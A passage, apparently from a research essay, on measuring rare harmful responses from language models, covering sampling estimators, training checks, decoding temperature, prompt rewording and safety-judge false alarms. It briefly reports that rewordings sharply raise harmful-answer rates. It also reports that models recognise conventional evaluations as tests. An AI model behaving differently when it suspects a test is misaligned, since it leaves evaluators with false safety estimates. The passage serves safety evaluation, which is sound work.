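*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces rare harmful responses without using a separate sampler. The method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to become harmful, judging from the model's internal activations. It copies those that seem more likely to become harmful and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the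 same. The estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is poor. Because every token comes from the original model, the same samples can be reused if the definition of harm changes, for example if the safety judge flags a new kind of harmful response after the runs have finished.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the best estimator depends on which errors matter most. When they penalized underestimates heavily, a method that tends to overestimate rare probabilities could score better than a less biased one. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer the more cautious method. Low bias matters more when comparing divergences, because a bias that differs between models could be mistaken for an effect of the objective.

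### Ruling out other explanations

Early stopping is the hardest problem, because every objective removes rare harmful responses slowly. One check is to train with each objective from two starting points, the reference model and a copy whose rate of harmful responses developers have already pushed below the target's. The target must use the original reference model in both cases. If the two runs end with the same harmful rate, that rate probably reflects the objective. If a large gap remains, the starting point still matters and training has not finished. Doubling the length of training is a check that takes less compute. Zhao and colleagues found that going from two to four passes through the data improved their standard methods only modestly, which suggested that those methods were close to convergence.

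Data coverage matters too. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier study that blamed the over-optimization of offline methods on responses missing from the data. They also describe another that found neither coverage nor data quality could convincingly explain why offline methods do worse than online ones. The test should therefore train a model with each divergence, both on the model's own samples and on a fixed dataset shared across divergences. If changing the data affects the results more than changing the divergence, the test supports neither claim about mass-covering.

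A low decoding temperature can hide the harmful tail. At temperature 1, the model samples from its actual distribution, while lower temperatures favor likely tokens. In a choice between two tokens, a temperature of 0.5 reduces a probability of one in 1,000 to about one in a million. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, produced harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, at least one harmful answer appeared for 74.0% of the requests to Llama and 63.9% of those to Qwen. The test should use temperature 1, since the target is defined there, and separately report results at the temperature users would get.

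The choice of prompts matters just as much. The same study asked another model to reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, stress that a model has no single failure rate, because the quantity being measured depends on the distribution of prompts. To make the prompts realistic, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use conversations like those the released model will have. This gave informative estimates of how often models would misbehave after release. The models took these conversations for tests about as rarely as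 they did real ones, whereas conventional evaluations are easier to recognize as tests.

An average over prompts can also hide a few very dangerous ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that each prompt produces the behavior, convert it to −log(−log p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest values against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line predicts how likely the worst prompt in a larger set is to produce the behavior. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000 in misuse tests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, and this assumption may fail when attackers adapt.

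Average reward is even less informative about the tail. In the first table, the excess harmful answers lower the model's average true reward by only about 0.0004 and the training objective J, whose maximum is 0.88, by about 0.00013. A developer who saw only these averages would have no reason to suspect that the model gives harmful answers 36 times as often as its target.

Finally, the judges must not make the same errors as the reward model. They did in Zhao and colleagues' larger experiments, which used one reward model for both training and judging. The safety judge should be trained on different data and by different raters, and doctors may need to check medical answers.

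False alarms are also a serious problem when harm is rare. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 will produce about 1,000 false alarms in a million responses that include only one harmful answer. Importance sampling makes each false alarm more damaging because ordinary responses have large weights. With the earlier sampler, which gives harmful responses half the time, one false alarm among 100 samples would raise the estimate from one in a million to about 2%. People should therefore check every flagged response with a large weight before including it in the estimate.
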